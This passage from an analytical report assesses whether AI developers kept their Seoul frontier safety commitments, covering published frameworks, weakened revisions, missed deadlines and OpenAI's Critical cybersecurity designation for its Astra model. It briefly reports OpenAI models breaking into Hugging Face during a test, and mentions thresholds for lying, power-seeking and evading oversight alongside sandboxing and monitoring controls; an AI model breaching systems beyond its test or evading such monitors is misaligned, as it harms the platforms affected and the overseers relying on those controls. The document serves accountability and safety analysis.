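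Another sentence in paragraph V comes closest to a progression duty. Companies should have processes to monitor whether their mitigations are adequate and to identify more of them "as needed to ensure risks remain below the pre-defined thresholds". If a company's models become more dangerous and its thresholds stay the same, it will have to add safeguards. But the company also sets the thresholds. Suppose Larkfield, the fictional developer from earlier, has promised to withhold any model that gives novices substantial help with a weapon, and it expects its next model to do so. It could build better safeguards, or it could redraw the threshold so that only help to experts counts, publish its reasons, and then test the model. The word "pre-defined" prevents Larkfield from moving the threshold after it sees the results, but not before it runs the tests.

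The signatories also committed to implement "current best practices" in frontier AI safety, such as red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find weaknesses), protecting model weights and rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities. "Current" could mean current in May 2024, or current at any given time, in which case the standard would rise as practice improves. The commitments do not name anyone to decide which meaning applies or what counts as best practice.

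It is also unclear whether the commitments set a minimum that companies must always meet. The approaches that "may evolve" are those in paragraphs I to VIII, and paragraph IV contains the promise not to deploy an unacceptably risky model. Read literally, this lets a company change even that promise if it explains why. A stricter reading is that companies may change how they keep risks below their thresholds but must still keep them there. On either reading, companies should still manage risks effectively, be accountable and be appropriately transparent, but these three general outcomes, listed above the paragraphs, are too broad to settle the question.

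The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a nonprofit's assessment of nine companies, concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally. Anthropic explained its change at length in February 2026. On the literal reading of the Seoul text, that explanation met its obligation to the other parties. On the stricter reading, the explanation is not enough unless Anthropic would still hold back a model whose risks it could not contain.

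The commitments have no enforcement process. Under paragraph VIII, companies explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part in assessing their risks and their adherence to their own frameworks. A company could satisfy this by saying that they take no part. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the *International AI Safety Report*, welcomed the commitments in 2024 but said that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

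### Who met the deadline

The dates in the table come from *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), which collected the public versions of every published framework. As before, "dropped" includes cases where the developer missed the deadline and never delivered.

| Signatory | First framework | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19 September 2023 | Kept, before signing |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | Kept, before signing |
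| Google DeepMind | 17 May 2024 | Kept, before signing |
| Naver | 17 June 2024 | Kept |
| Magic | 2 July 2024 | Kept, before signing |
| Meta | 3 February 2025 | Kept |
| G42 | 6 February 2025 | Kept |
| Microsoft | 8 February 2025 | Kept |
| Amazon | 9 February 2025 | Kept |
| xAI | 10 February 2025 | Kept, with a draft |
| Cohere | 11 February 2025 | Kept, on the summit's second day |
| NVIDIA | 17 February 2025 | Kept late |
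| IBM | None, only a summary of existing governance practices | Dropped |
| Samsung Electronics | None on severe risks, only a framework for on-device AI | Dropped |
| Inflection AI | None | Dropped |
| Mistral AI | None | Dropped |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | Dropped |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | None | Dropped |
| MiniMax | None | Dropped |
| 01.AI | None | Dropped |

Eleven companies published a framework on time, one published late, and eight have published nothing that qualifies. These totals slightly overstate the deadline's effect, because some companies had a framework before they signed. Of the sixteen original signatories, thirteen had none in May 2024. Seven of those thirteen published one by the end of the summit, and the other six never have.

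The deadline does seem to have influenced the companies that published. Six of those seven did so between 3 and 11 February 2025, after more than eight months in which only Naver had published. It is hard to think of another reason for so many to publish within nine days.

xAI's document was a draft, and the company did not issue a final version until August 2025. METR and Zhu both count the draft as a published framework, and nothing in the Seoul text rules one out. Whether xAI kept its own promise to finish the draft is a separate question. NVIDIA has a better excuse than most for being late, since it joined only days before the summit. An early edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, still had it among the companies without a framework.

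A company could also publish on time and publish very little. In its December 2025 comparison, METR found no capability thresholds in the frameworks of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. Cohere's was the only one of the twelve with no conditions for halting either deployment or development. It deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. When Cohere signed the commitments, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, similarly listed misinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns. It is doubtful whether such a framework is "focused on severe risks". The lack of capability thresholds is in itself less of a problem, because the commitments allow companies to define thresholds in other ways, such as by estimates of risk or by where they deploy a model.

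### The eight without a framework

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) states that eight of the twenty signatories had failed to honour their commitment. The eight include all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI), but the paper notes that the problem is not specific to Chinese companies.

The count was the same in September 2026. A later edition of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories as having no framework and describes IBM and Samsung separately. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that neither Mistral nor Zhipu had published a framework. Zhu's corpus, finished in September, still includes twelve publishers. Zhu was tracing revisions, not searching for new publishers, so the evidence is thinner for less closely watched signatories such as the Technology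 Innovation Institute, an Emirati research body.

The promise to publish has no exception for companies that do not build frontier AI, which the commitments define as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Some of the eight might say that they have nothing to cover, because the commitments apply only to frontier AI and a company that does not build it has few severe risks to write about. Such a company could easily have written a short document explaining its position. The argument is also weak for Mistral and Zhipu, which the Future of Life Institute treats as two of the world's nine leading AI companies. Inflection evidently expected to have something to show. When it signed, its co-founder Reid Hoffman looked forward to "discussing our safety framework alongside other companies" in France.

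MiniMax and 01.AI joined only days before 10 February, too late for anyone to reasonably expect a finished framework from them by then. NVIDIA was in the same position, but it finished its framework in about ten days. The two Chinese companies have since had more than a year and a half. They can also work from a Chinese framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based social enterprise, published in July 2025 for other developers to adopt. It sets "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that a model should not cross.

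Mistral may have an unpublished framework. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which commits companies whose models pose systemic risks to keep a framework and share it with the regulator. An unpublished framework would have some safety value, but it would not fulfil a promise to publish.

### Which frameworks have changed

Seven of the twelve publishers had issued at least one new version by September 2026, according to Zhu.

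| Company | Labelled versions | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | September 2023; October 2024; March and May 2025; February, April (two), May and July 2026 |
| xAI | 5 | February (two drafts), August and December 2025; June 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | May 2024; February and September 2025; April 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2 | December 2023; April 2025 |
| Meta | 2 | February 2025; April 2026 |
| Microsoft | 2 | February 2025; February 2026 |
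| Naver | 2 | June 2024; July 2026 |

Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA had each published one version and never replaced it. Anthropic's July version, 3.4, was still its latest in November 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*. OpenAI had gone the longest of the seven without a new version, but it may publish one soon. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks.

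Ten of the nineteen reissues came in the first seven months of 2026, five of them from Anthropic. New legal duties are a better explanation for this timing than the Seoul commitments, whose only deadline had passed a year before. California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026, two days after xAI reissued its framework, and the Future of Life Institute links the recent updates to approaching deadlines in the US and the EU. Microsoft wrote in its 2026 changelog that it was changing how often it updates its framework to match its regulatory obligations.

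The number of versions is a poor measure of how much a company has changed its safety framework. Two of xAI's five versions are drafts published ten days apart, and Zhu found one material change between them. A material change alters what a commitment requires, when it applies or how firmly it binds. Anthropic's version 3.0 contained 86 such changes, while version 3.1, published five weeks later, contained five.

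Some changes do not appear in the count. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without giving them a new version label. Most of the edits were trivial, such as a corrected surname or a repaired link, but Meta made a substantive change. In March 2025 it deleted words from the scope of its framework, keeping the same version number, so that the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most capable ones.

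### Why a new version settles little

A new version of a framework can be weaker than the old one. In February 2026 Microsoft went from promising to discuss improvements to its framework every six months to promising to do so every twelve. In April 2026 Meta changed its rule for high-risk models from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", provided the safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 strengthened more commitments than it weakened, ten against six by Zhu's count, but that is unusual. About three-quarters of all the changes Zhu traced between versions weakened, removed or relocated a commitment.

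Even a stricter framework would not prove that a company had kept its Seoul promise, because paragraph V commits it to invest in its ability to manage risk. It could tighten its thresholds every quarter without investing in better tests or safeguards. A company might also adopt a new rule some time before putting it into practice. By June 2026, the Future of Life Institute judged that Anthropic and Meta had implemented most of their frameworks, though for Anthropic it relied on the company's own survey answers. It judged that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were still implementing theirs.

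For the same reason, a company that has never reissued its framework may be complying. Amazon could have built much better tests for biological risk since February 2025 without changing its policy for running them. Anthropic's tests have been outside its policy since 2024, so progress on them would not appear in later versions. Companies also describe their practices elsewhere. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post of 18 November 2026, explains how the company uses sandboxes, monitoring and other safeguards from training through to release.

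The right label for paragraph V is therefore "cannot be judged from public evidence", whether a company has published nine versions of its framework or one. To apply any other label, an outsider would need to know what the company spends on safety, how its tests have improved, and whether its safeguards have kept pace with its models. The eight companies without a framework are in a worse position, because they haven't published the thresholds that their mitigations are supposed to keep risks below.

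### Public updates, with reasons

The promise to explain changes is easier to judge, at least when a company changes its published text. Zhu looked for each company's own account of each revision, whether a changelog, a marked-up copy or an announcement. Six of the seven companies with several versions of their framework published an account of every labelled revision, though these accounts are often incomplete.

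xAI published none for any of its four revisions. It did publish the new versions, so a reader willing to compare them line by line could discover what had changed. But the signatories promised reasons as well. xAI might argue that it had only edited its wording, and that its approach had not evolved. This could work for the second draft, with its single material change. It is much less plausible for the revisions of August 2025 and June 2026, in which Zhu found 34 and 44. On this evidence xAI dropped the duty to explain, even though it revised its framework more often than any signatory except Anthropic.

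Meta may also have fallen short when it replaced its framework file in March 2025 without explaining the change. The new file narrowed the scope of the whole framework, which is surely a change of approach. In the changelog for the 2026 version, by contrast, Meta plainly states that it would now deploy some models it would previously have held back.

Outsiders can check this promise only against published texts. If a company stopped running a test or relaxed a safeguard without editing its framework, it would still have to explain the change publicly, but outsiders would not know to ask for an explanation.

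### What governments did next

The host governments have done little in public to follow up. The UK government's page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has had one update since publication, on 7 February 2025, which added the new signatories. The update did not list which companies had published safety frameworks or set a new deadline for those that had not.

Governments also took on a related task at Seoul. *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, a UK government press release of 22 May 2024, announced that 27 countries and the EU would work on shared thresholds for severe risk. They wanted proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit. Their examples of severe risks were models that could meaningfully help people outside governments to make chemical or biological weapons, and models that could evade human oversight. Outsiders could have compared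 the companies' own thresholds with any that the governments agreed. There is no public sign that the governments agreed on any in Paris. There is also no sign that the Paris summit, or the one India hosted in February 2026, reviewed the signatory companies' records or set them another deadline.

Nonprofits and academics have tracked compliance instead. They can report that a company has published nothing, but they have no formal role under the commitments and cannot require it to respond.

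Dan Hendrycks, then a safety adviser to xAI, said in 2024 that the Seoul commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation. As Zhang and colleagues describe, California and New York have since passed laws that require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and the EU has put a similar duty into a code that companies can use to show they comply with its AI Act.

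## Google DeepMind, xAI and Magic: promises to complete a framework later

Google DeepMind, xAI and Magic each published an unfinished framework and promised to complete it. Google DeepMind and xAI set dates for doing so, while Magic tied completion to a score on a coding test.

| Company | What it undertook | When it fell due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | "We aim to have this initial framework fully implemented by early 2025" | Early 2025 | Cannot be judged from public evidence, although the company reports that it did so |
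| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Review the framework periodically and publish substantive revisions "as appropriate" | No fixed date | Kept |
| xAI, February 2025 | "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months" | 10 May 2025 | Kept late, on 20 August 2025 |
| Magic, July 2024 | Add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to its policy | When a model scores above 50 percent on the LiveCodeBench coding test | Cannot be judged from public evidence |

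### What Google DeepMind still had to do in 2024

The promise of full implementation appears in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), Google DeepMind's announcement of 17 May. The framework itself (Google DeepMind, 2024) omits the word "fully" and adds that the company expected early 2025 to be well before the risks materialised.

The first version defined Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), Google DeepMind's name for capability thresholds, in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The company still had to define "early warning evaluations", tests with a pass mark low enough to flag a model that might reach a CCL before the next round of testing. It aimed to run them after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the training that follows a model's main training run. If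 a model reached the pass mark, the company would write a response plan.

For those plans it had drawn up five levels of security, numbered 0 to 4, and four levels of protection for deployed models, but it had not yet decided which level each CCL required. In 2024 it said that a model able to help amateurs make known biological weapons would need better protection than usual, but it did not specify how much better.

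Google DeepMind therefore had to put the framework into practice and finish writing it. Outsiders can follow the writing fairly well because the first version ends with a list of issues to address in future versions.

| Left for later in May 2024 | What followed |
|---|---|
| Match each CCL to a security level | Version 2.0 (February 2025) recommended a level for each |
| Match each CCL to a deployment level | Version 2.0 used one review procedure for every misuse CCL instead |
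| Consider protection against misaligned AI | Version 2.0 had an initial approach, and version 3.0 (September 2025) extended it |
| Consider chemical, radiological and nuclear risks | Version 3.1 (April 2026) covers them alongside biological ones |
| Explore alerting outside bodies | In version 2.0 the company aimed to inform governments if a model posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |

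The change to deployment levels was probably an improvement. In 2024, only the upper levels required proof before release that safeguards worked. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) describes a procedure in which Google DeepMind writes a safety case for any model that reaches a misuse CCL. The safety case is an assessable argument that safeguards have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level, and a corporate governance body must approve it before general release.

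Google DeepMind also extended the framework beyond its 2024 list. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) announced a CCL for harmful manipulation, which covers models that could be misused to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. It also expanded safety-case reviews to include large internal deployments of models with advanced machine learning research abilities. In April 2026 the company added Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for less extreme risks.

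The company has, however, kept a good deal of freedom over planning ahead. In 2024 it listed preparing mitigation plans "in advance" among the core components of such frameworks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still lists proactive plans, but it also allows the company to choose specific safeguards after a model has reached a threshold. The company's stated reason is that nobody can always anticipate which safeguards will suit models beyond the current frontier. A model can also proceed without the recommended security level if the company judges its existing security adequate, for instance because it matches what other developers apply to similar models.

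### What could show that a framework is in use

On 4 February 2025 Google DeepMind reported that it had applied the framework when evaluating its most advanced models, including Gemini 2.0. The date fits its early 2025 target. It published version 2.0 in the same post, a week before the Paris summit, as Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted.

The statement is credible but limited. Dragan and colleagues had written nine months earlier that the company's safety team had built an evaluation suite and tried it on its best models, so the testing did not have to start from nothing. But the statement is about the processes for evaluating models, and does not mention the security levels or whether the company was testing as often as it had intended. Version 2.0 also replaced the initial framework that same day, so nobody could observe the finished first version in operation.

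Different parts of the framework would need different evidence:

- **Evaluations.** A dated report with the tests, pass marks and results would show that the company had run them on a particular model. Google DeepMind now refers readers to safety reports and model cards for this purpose, including those for Gemini 3 Pro.
- **Frequency.** Outsiders would need the date of each round of testing and the growth in effective compute since the last one. A report on a released model gives them one date at most.
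- **Security.** The company could name the level it had reached and have an outside specialist confirm it. A description of its controls would not show whether they worked.
- **Response plans.** These come into use only when a model reaches the warning mark. Before that, the company could show that it had a procedure and people responsible for it, but not that they would follow it.

The last of these is a problem for any framework built on if-then commitments. If a company's models have never come near a threshold, it may have implemented everything or only the tests, and its public record would look much the same either way. Google DeepMind probably did the evaluation part on time, but nobody outside the company can confirm that it implemented the framework in full, so the label is "cannot be judged".

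*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review of the 2026 text, makes a related criticism. It is positive about the new tracked levels and the stronger security standard, but calls the governance section thin. It also finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

The promise to review and revise is much easier to judge. Google DeepMind released its four versions about nine, eight and seven months apart, more often than the yearly update it had promised by the end of 2025. It gave some explanation for each revision, although for version 3.1 it only added two short paragraphs to its post from the previous September.

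### xAI's three months

On 10 February 2025, the first day of the Paris summit, xAI (2025) published an eight-page draft framework and wrote that it planned to release an updated version within three months, by 10 May. On 20 February, xAI (2025) posted a second draft containing the same sentence. Counting from that draft, the deadline would be 20 May.

xAI missed both dates. Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, reported the lapse on 14 May and credited The Midas Project, a watchdog group, with noticing it. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes a TechCrunch article that relies on the same group. The reports are not independent of one another, but this hardly matters, because the dates on xAI's own documents confirm them.

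Both reports describe the missing document as a "finalized" framework, whereas xAI had promised an "updated" one. The second draft, released within ten days of the promise, doesn't count as that update, because xAI repeated the promise in it and evidently thought it still owed something. xAI could better defend itself by pointing out that it wrote "plan to", which, like "aim to", states only an intention.

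xAI published the next version on 20 August, 102 days after the date it had originally planned. The work took a little over six months instead of three. The draft had covered only future models not yet in development, so the delay also prolonged the time in which xAI's existing models had no framework. xAI released Grok 4 in July, during that period.

### How much of the draft xAI completed

xAI's draft listed six benchmarks for dangerous knowledge and skills in biology and cybersecurity, but gave the threshold for each as "X%", with an example. It left five more blanks for loss of control, one for lying and four for a model's values, such as how much it cared about gaining power. xAI intended to choose the benchmarks and set the malicious-use thresholds in a future version.

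Some of xAI's example thresholds were demanding. It suggested a maximum score of 15 percent on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical questions about laboratory work with viruses. Expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent in their own specialities, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4 percent. xAI also wrote that its safeguards would be adequate only if Grok stayed within the stated thresholds. If it had adopted the 15 percent threshold, it would have had to keep Grok's score below half of what leading models had already achieved.

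xAI (2025) set two thresholds in the August version. One came from the draft's blanks: a model must lie in fewer than half of cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers when asked neutrally with its answers under pressure to lie. That is the figure the draft had given as an example, and it is a lenient one, since a model that lied 49 percent of the time would pass.

The other threshold, which was new, requires a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in an internal biology and chemistry set built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. It measures whether the model refuses, whereas the draft's virology threshold would have measured how well the model performed. A refusal test is a sensible check on a safeguard, and it lets xAI train a model that knows a lot of biology. But it is harder for outsiders to repeat, because the questions are not public.

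xAI did not set a threshold for any of the six malicious-use benchmarks in the draft. It kept most of them as measuring tools, dropped one, and set no numerical limit for cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, it relied on training its models to refuse clearly criminal requests, because outside assessments had found the models less capable than a human professional. It also removed the four thresholds on a model's values and the tests behind them.

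The August version is more substantial in other respects. xAI named five critical steps in making a biological or chemical weapon, from planning to laboratory methods, and described filters that block detailed help with them. It also stated that it "has implemented" security sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor from stealing its critical model information, whereas in February it had stated only an intention to do so.

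xAI weakened several emergency promises at the same time. In the draft, it "would immediately notify" law enforcement if it learned of an imminent and significantly harmful event. By August, it "may notify" them if it decided this was warranted. The draft also said xAI would shut down a system if continuing to run it would materially and unjustifiably raise the chance of catastrophe. By August, this was also something xAI "may" do.

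The deadline is still labeled "kept late" because xAI promised an updated version and delivered one. But the update left part of the original work undone and added another promise of the same kind. In the sections on malicious use and loss of control, xAI wrote that it planned to add thresholds tied to other benchmarks, but it gave no date for either.

xAI revised the framework twice more. On 31 December xAI (2025) renamed it the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework and referred to outside standards, such as the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute. In June xAI (2026) included the risk of harmful manipulation. Since xAI explained none of its revisions, as Zhu found, anyone who wants to know that "would" became "may" has to put the February and August texts side by side.

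### Magic's 50 percent

Magic was much smaller than Google DeepMind and in July 2024 had no model that it considered dangerous. Its AGI Readiness Policy postponed most of the work until a model was capable enough to justify it. If a model scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench at the end of a training run, Magic would add a full set of dangerous-capability evaluations and planned safeguards to the policy before releasing that model or developing its models much further. Magic also kept private thresholds on its own coding tests, which would trigger the same work.

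In its 2024 comparison of frameworks, METR summarised the policy as a commitment not to deploy frontier coding models before evaluating them for dangerous capabilities and putting mitigations in place.

LiveCodeBench is a public benchmark of programming contest problems. Its maintainers keep adding dated problems, so developers can test a model on ones published after its training data was collected. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the leading models of mid-2024, solved 48.8 percent of the problems from April and May 2024 on the first attempt. Magic's threshold was therefore close to the level of the best public models at the time, and Magic was in effect promising to finish its framework when its own models caught up with them.

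A coding score is little direct evidence of whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. But it is easy to obtain, and a false alarm would only have made Magic write its plans early. Scores also depend on which problems the developer uses. A model may have seen old problems in training, which would raise its score and trigger the duty sooner, while new problems may be harder and delay it.

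Magic does not appear to have published a LiveCodeBench score for any of its models, and it had not replaced its 2024 policy by September 2026. It may never have finished training a model that passed 50 percent, in which case its promise to put evaluations in the policy is not yet due. Or it may have passed that mark and written nothing, in which case it has dropped the promise. It could also have written the evaluations and kept them private, but that would not satisfy the promise.

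To compete commercially by 2026, a coding model would have to score far above 50 percent on the problems from spring 2024. If Magic has trained a competitive model since 2024, the duty has probably taken effect. Outsiders could test any model that Magic opened to the public, because the benchmark is public. They cannot test a model that Magic keeps internal, even though the promise applied from the end of training.

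### METR's template for developers below the frontier

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a draft policy that developers can adapt, shows how a promise like Magic's can work with fewer gaps. It divides a company's duties into two sets. The "Pre-Frontier Measures" apply at once and consist mostly of inexpensive tests. The "Frontier Measures" take effect when any of three conditions fails:

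1. The company's models score below a general capability threshold, set conservatively below the best models of early 2024, on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming.
2. They score below "pre-hazard" thresholds on inexpensive tests related to weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. LiveCodeBench is one of the suggested tests for AI research.
3. The company has not specially trained them on chemical or biological data.

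METR lets each company fill in the scores but advises setting the pre-hazard thresholds significantly below both human experts and the reference models. For LiveCodeBench, the reference score is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 48.8 percent. Magic's threshold of 50 percent was slightly above that, so a company following METR's advice would have had to act sooner than Magic.

Under the template, the company also estimates from its earlier models how much computing power it would take to cross each threshold, so that it has warning before a model does. It shares its scores and forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months and publishes its scores with each model release. When a model crosses a threshold, a named person or team tells the chief executive, the auditor and the rest of the company that the stricter measures now apply.

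Those measures already exist in outline. The company must run a fuller evaluation of the first model to cross the threshold, repeat it at least every six months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and submit the findings to a third party. It must halt frontier development if it cannot confirm within four weeks of starting an evaluation that its security matches the model's capabilities. METR cautions that this part may be inadequate for the most advanced developers and suggests making it considerably more detailed.

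Under the template, a high score brings existing rules into force, whereas Magic's policy required the company to start writing the rules after a high score, when it had a valuable new model waiting for release. Anthropic's ASL-4 pledge had the same conflict of interest.

### Dates and scores in practice

xAI's date worked well as an alarm. A watchdog group needed only a calendar and xAI's website to notice the lapse, and the press reported it within four days. Whether the publicity hurried xAI along is unknown, and the update still took another three months. Google DeepMind's "early 2025" was vaguer, and if the company had said nothing, critics could have argued for weeks about when it was late.

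Neither date depended on what the models could do, which is the usual weakness of tying a commitment to a date. A date also gives a company an incentive to publish something by then, or soon after, and settle the difficult parts later. This is roughly how xAI came to publish a framework without a threshold for cyberattacks.

Magic's trigger was better chosen, since the work would fall due when its models became more capable, however long that took. This is a reasonable way for a small company that might never reach the frontier to avoid useless work. But more than two years have passed without any public sign of whether the condition was met.

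Publishing the scores would remove much of this uncertainty, but a company that releases nothing may also publish no scores. Fixed publication dates can at least let outsiders see that a score is missing. Suppose Larkfield promises to complete its framework when a model passes 50 percent on a fixed set of problems, and to publish its highest score, including for unreleased models, every January and July. If it publishes 43 percent in January, it doesn't have to complete the framework yet. If July passes without a score, outsiders know that it has broken its promise to report, though they can't tell whether it now has to complete the framework.

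## OpenAI's Critical level and the arrival of GPT-6 Astra

Magic has never said publicly whether a model set off its trigger, but OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. The framework did not specify safeguards for that level, and OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified them. It paused some of its work on Astra, continued the rest under stricter controls, and began releasing the model on 3 September. By early December there was no public sign of a revised framework.

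### What High and Critical require

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated 15 April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and sets two capability thresholds for each, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A Critical capability brings a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent".

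For cybersecurity, the two levels compare as follows.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or automate the finding and exploiting of useful vulnerabilities | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone |
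| When safeguards are due | Security controls during development; protection against misuse before external release; protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use | During development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model |
| What the safeguards are | Six pages of examples and required security practices | Not specified |

The only instruction in the framework's Critical row for cybersecurity is to "halt further development" until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI gave the same instruction for the other two areas. It also wrote that it had no Critical models yet and expected to update the framework again before any reached that level.

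Like the pause rule behind Anthropic's ASL-4 pledge, the halt gives OpenAI a strong reason to write the standard early, because a late standard would delay its most valuable model.

However, the wording leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. It must specify the standard but doesn't have to publish it. "Further development" could mean all training of the model in question, or only training that makes it more capable. The company also judges its own compliance. Its Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and can do so without the group's involvement. The board may reverse the decision.

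The halt ends once OpenAI specifies a standard, but the company must also put safeguards in place that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development. The framework requires each safeguard to have a measure of how well it works and a threshold it must meet.

### How the 2023 version dealt with Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined all four of its risk levels, from low to critical, from the start. OpenAI scored each model before and after applying mitigations. It could release only models that scored medium or below after mitigation, and continue developing only those that scored high or below. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, approved of the separate thresholds for deployment and further training.

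In 2025 OpenAI rejected this method because it relied on rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model. That criticism is fair, since a model that refuses to answer a test question may still be able to answer it when jailbroken. OpenAI replaced the second score with an assessment of each safeguard at the High level, and with a standard it had not yet written at the Critical level.

Two other changes mattered when Astra arrived. The 2023 version let OpenAI keep working on a Critical model to make it safer, but the 2025 version has no such exception. OpenAI also promised in 2023 to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time effective compute doubled, as the forum post *OpenAI preparedness framework* notes. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI tests every covered model before deployment, but it tests a model during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk at that stage.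 Safeguards for a Critical model are due during development, so OpenAI could discover that it needed them after they were due.

OpenAI presented the 2025 version as an improvement, promising in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) stronger requirements for minimizing risk and clearer guidance on how it would evaluate models. A critique from the same month, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, agreed that the structure was more sensible and welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company. But it found that the passages on safeguards generally did not set a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This applies even to High, for which OpenAI had listed possible measures. OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, which had its own Critical threshold in 2023. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi called the company's argument for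 this "entirely unpersuasive".

### From High to Critical in seven months

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI launches GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treats as High in cybersecurity |
| 28 May | It publishes a separate framework to meet its legal duties |
| July | During a test, OpenAI models break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later pauses some frontier training for two weeks |
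| 7 August | It announces that it cannot rule out Critical for Astra, and pauses Astra work that does not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | It describes the new requirements and promises to revise the Preparedness Framework. Its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | It restarts the large run |
| 1 September | It designates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient for release |
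| 3 September | It begins the rollout, with the strongest cyber functions restricted |

OpenAI reached its first conclusion on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It based the conclusion on a few days of internal test results and the opinions of experts. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident.

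OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the final designation. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found new flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

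The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples cover only a few, so outsiders can't confirm the designation from the post alone. But they have little reason to suspect that OpenAI exaggerated, because the designation brought extra safeguards, delays and restrictions on a product it was about to sell.

### When the duty fell due

The halt could have been required from 7 August, when OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached Critical, or from 1 September, when OpenAI designated it Critical. The earlier date seems right. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the legal document it published in May, the company had treated models as over a threshold whenever it could not rule out that they had crossed it. Anthropic took the same approach when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. The Preparedness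 Framework also requires extra safeguards for models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical.

Astra may have crossed the threshold even earlier, because the version that OpenAI tested in early August presumably had its abilities before anyone measured them. In its August and September posts, OpenAI did not say when it began training Astra, when its staff first used the model, or which stage of training the tests covered, so outsiders cannot work out how long the company had a Critical model without knowing it.

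### Whether OpenAI wrote a Critical standard

OpenAI had a good opportunity to write one in May, ten weeks before it had to. Its legal framework divides cyber risk into three tiers, and its description of the third tier repeats the Critical threshold almost word for word. But it sets no safeguards specific to that tier. OpenAI promised only to tailor its measures to each model and not to deploy any model whose remaining risk was unacceptable. In its announcement (2026), OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the new document did not replace it.

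More specific requirements followed in August. On 7 August OpenAI said it was introducing isolated test environments, limits on network and tool access, stronger protection for model weights, and monitoring of all uses of Astra as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives more detail:

- **Isolation.** Code that a model writes must run in a stronger sandbox, and a single breach should not give access to the internet or to other internal networks.
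- **Monitoring.** Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators.
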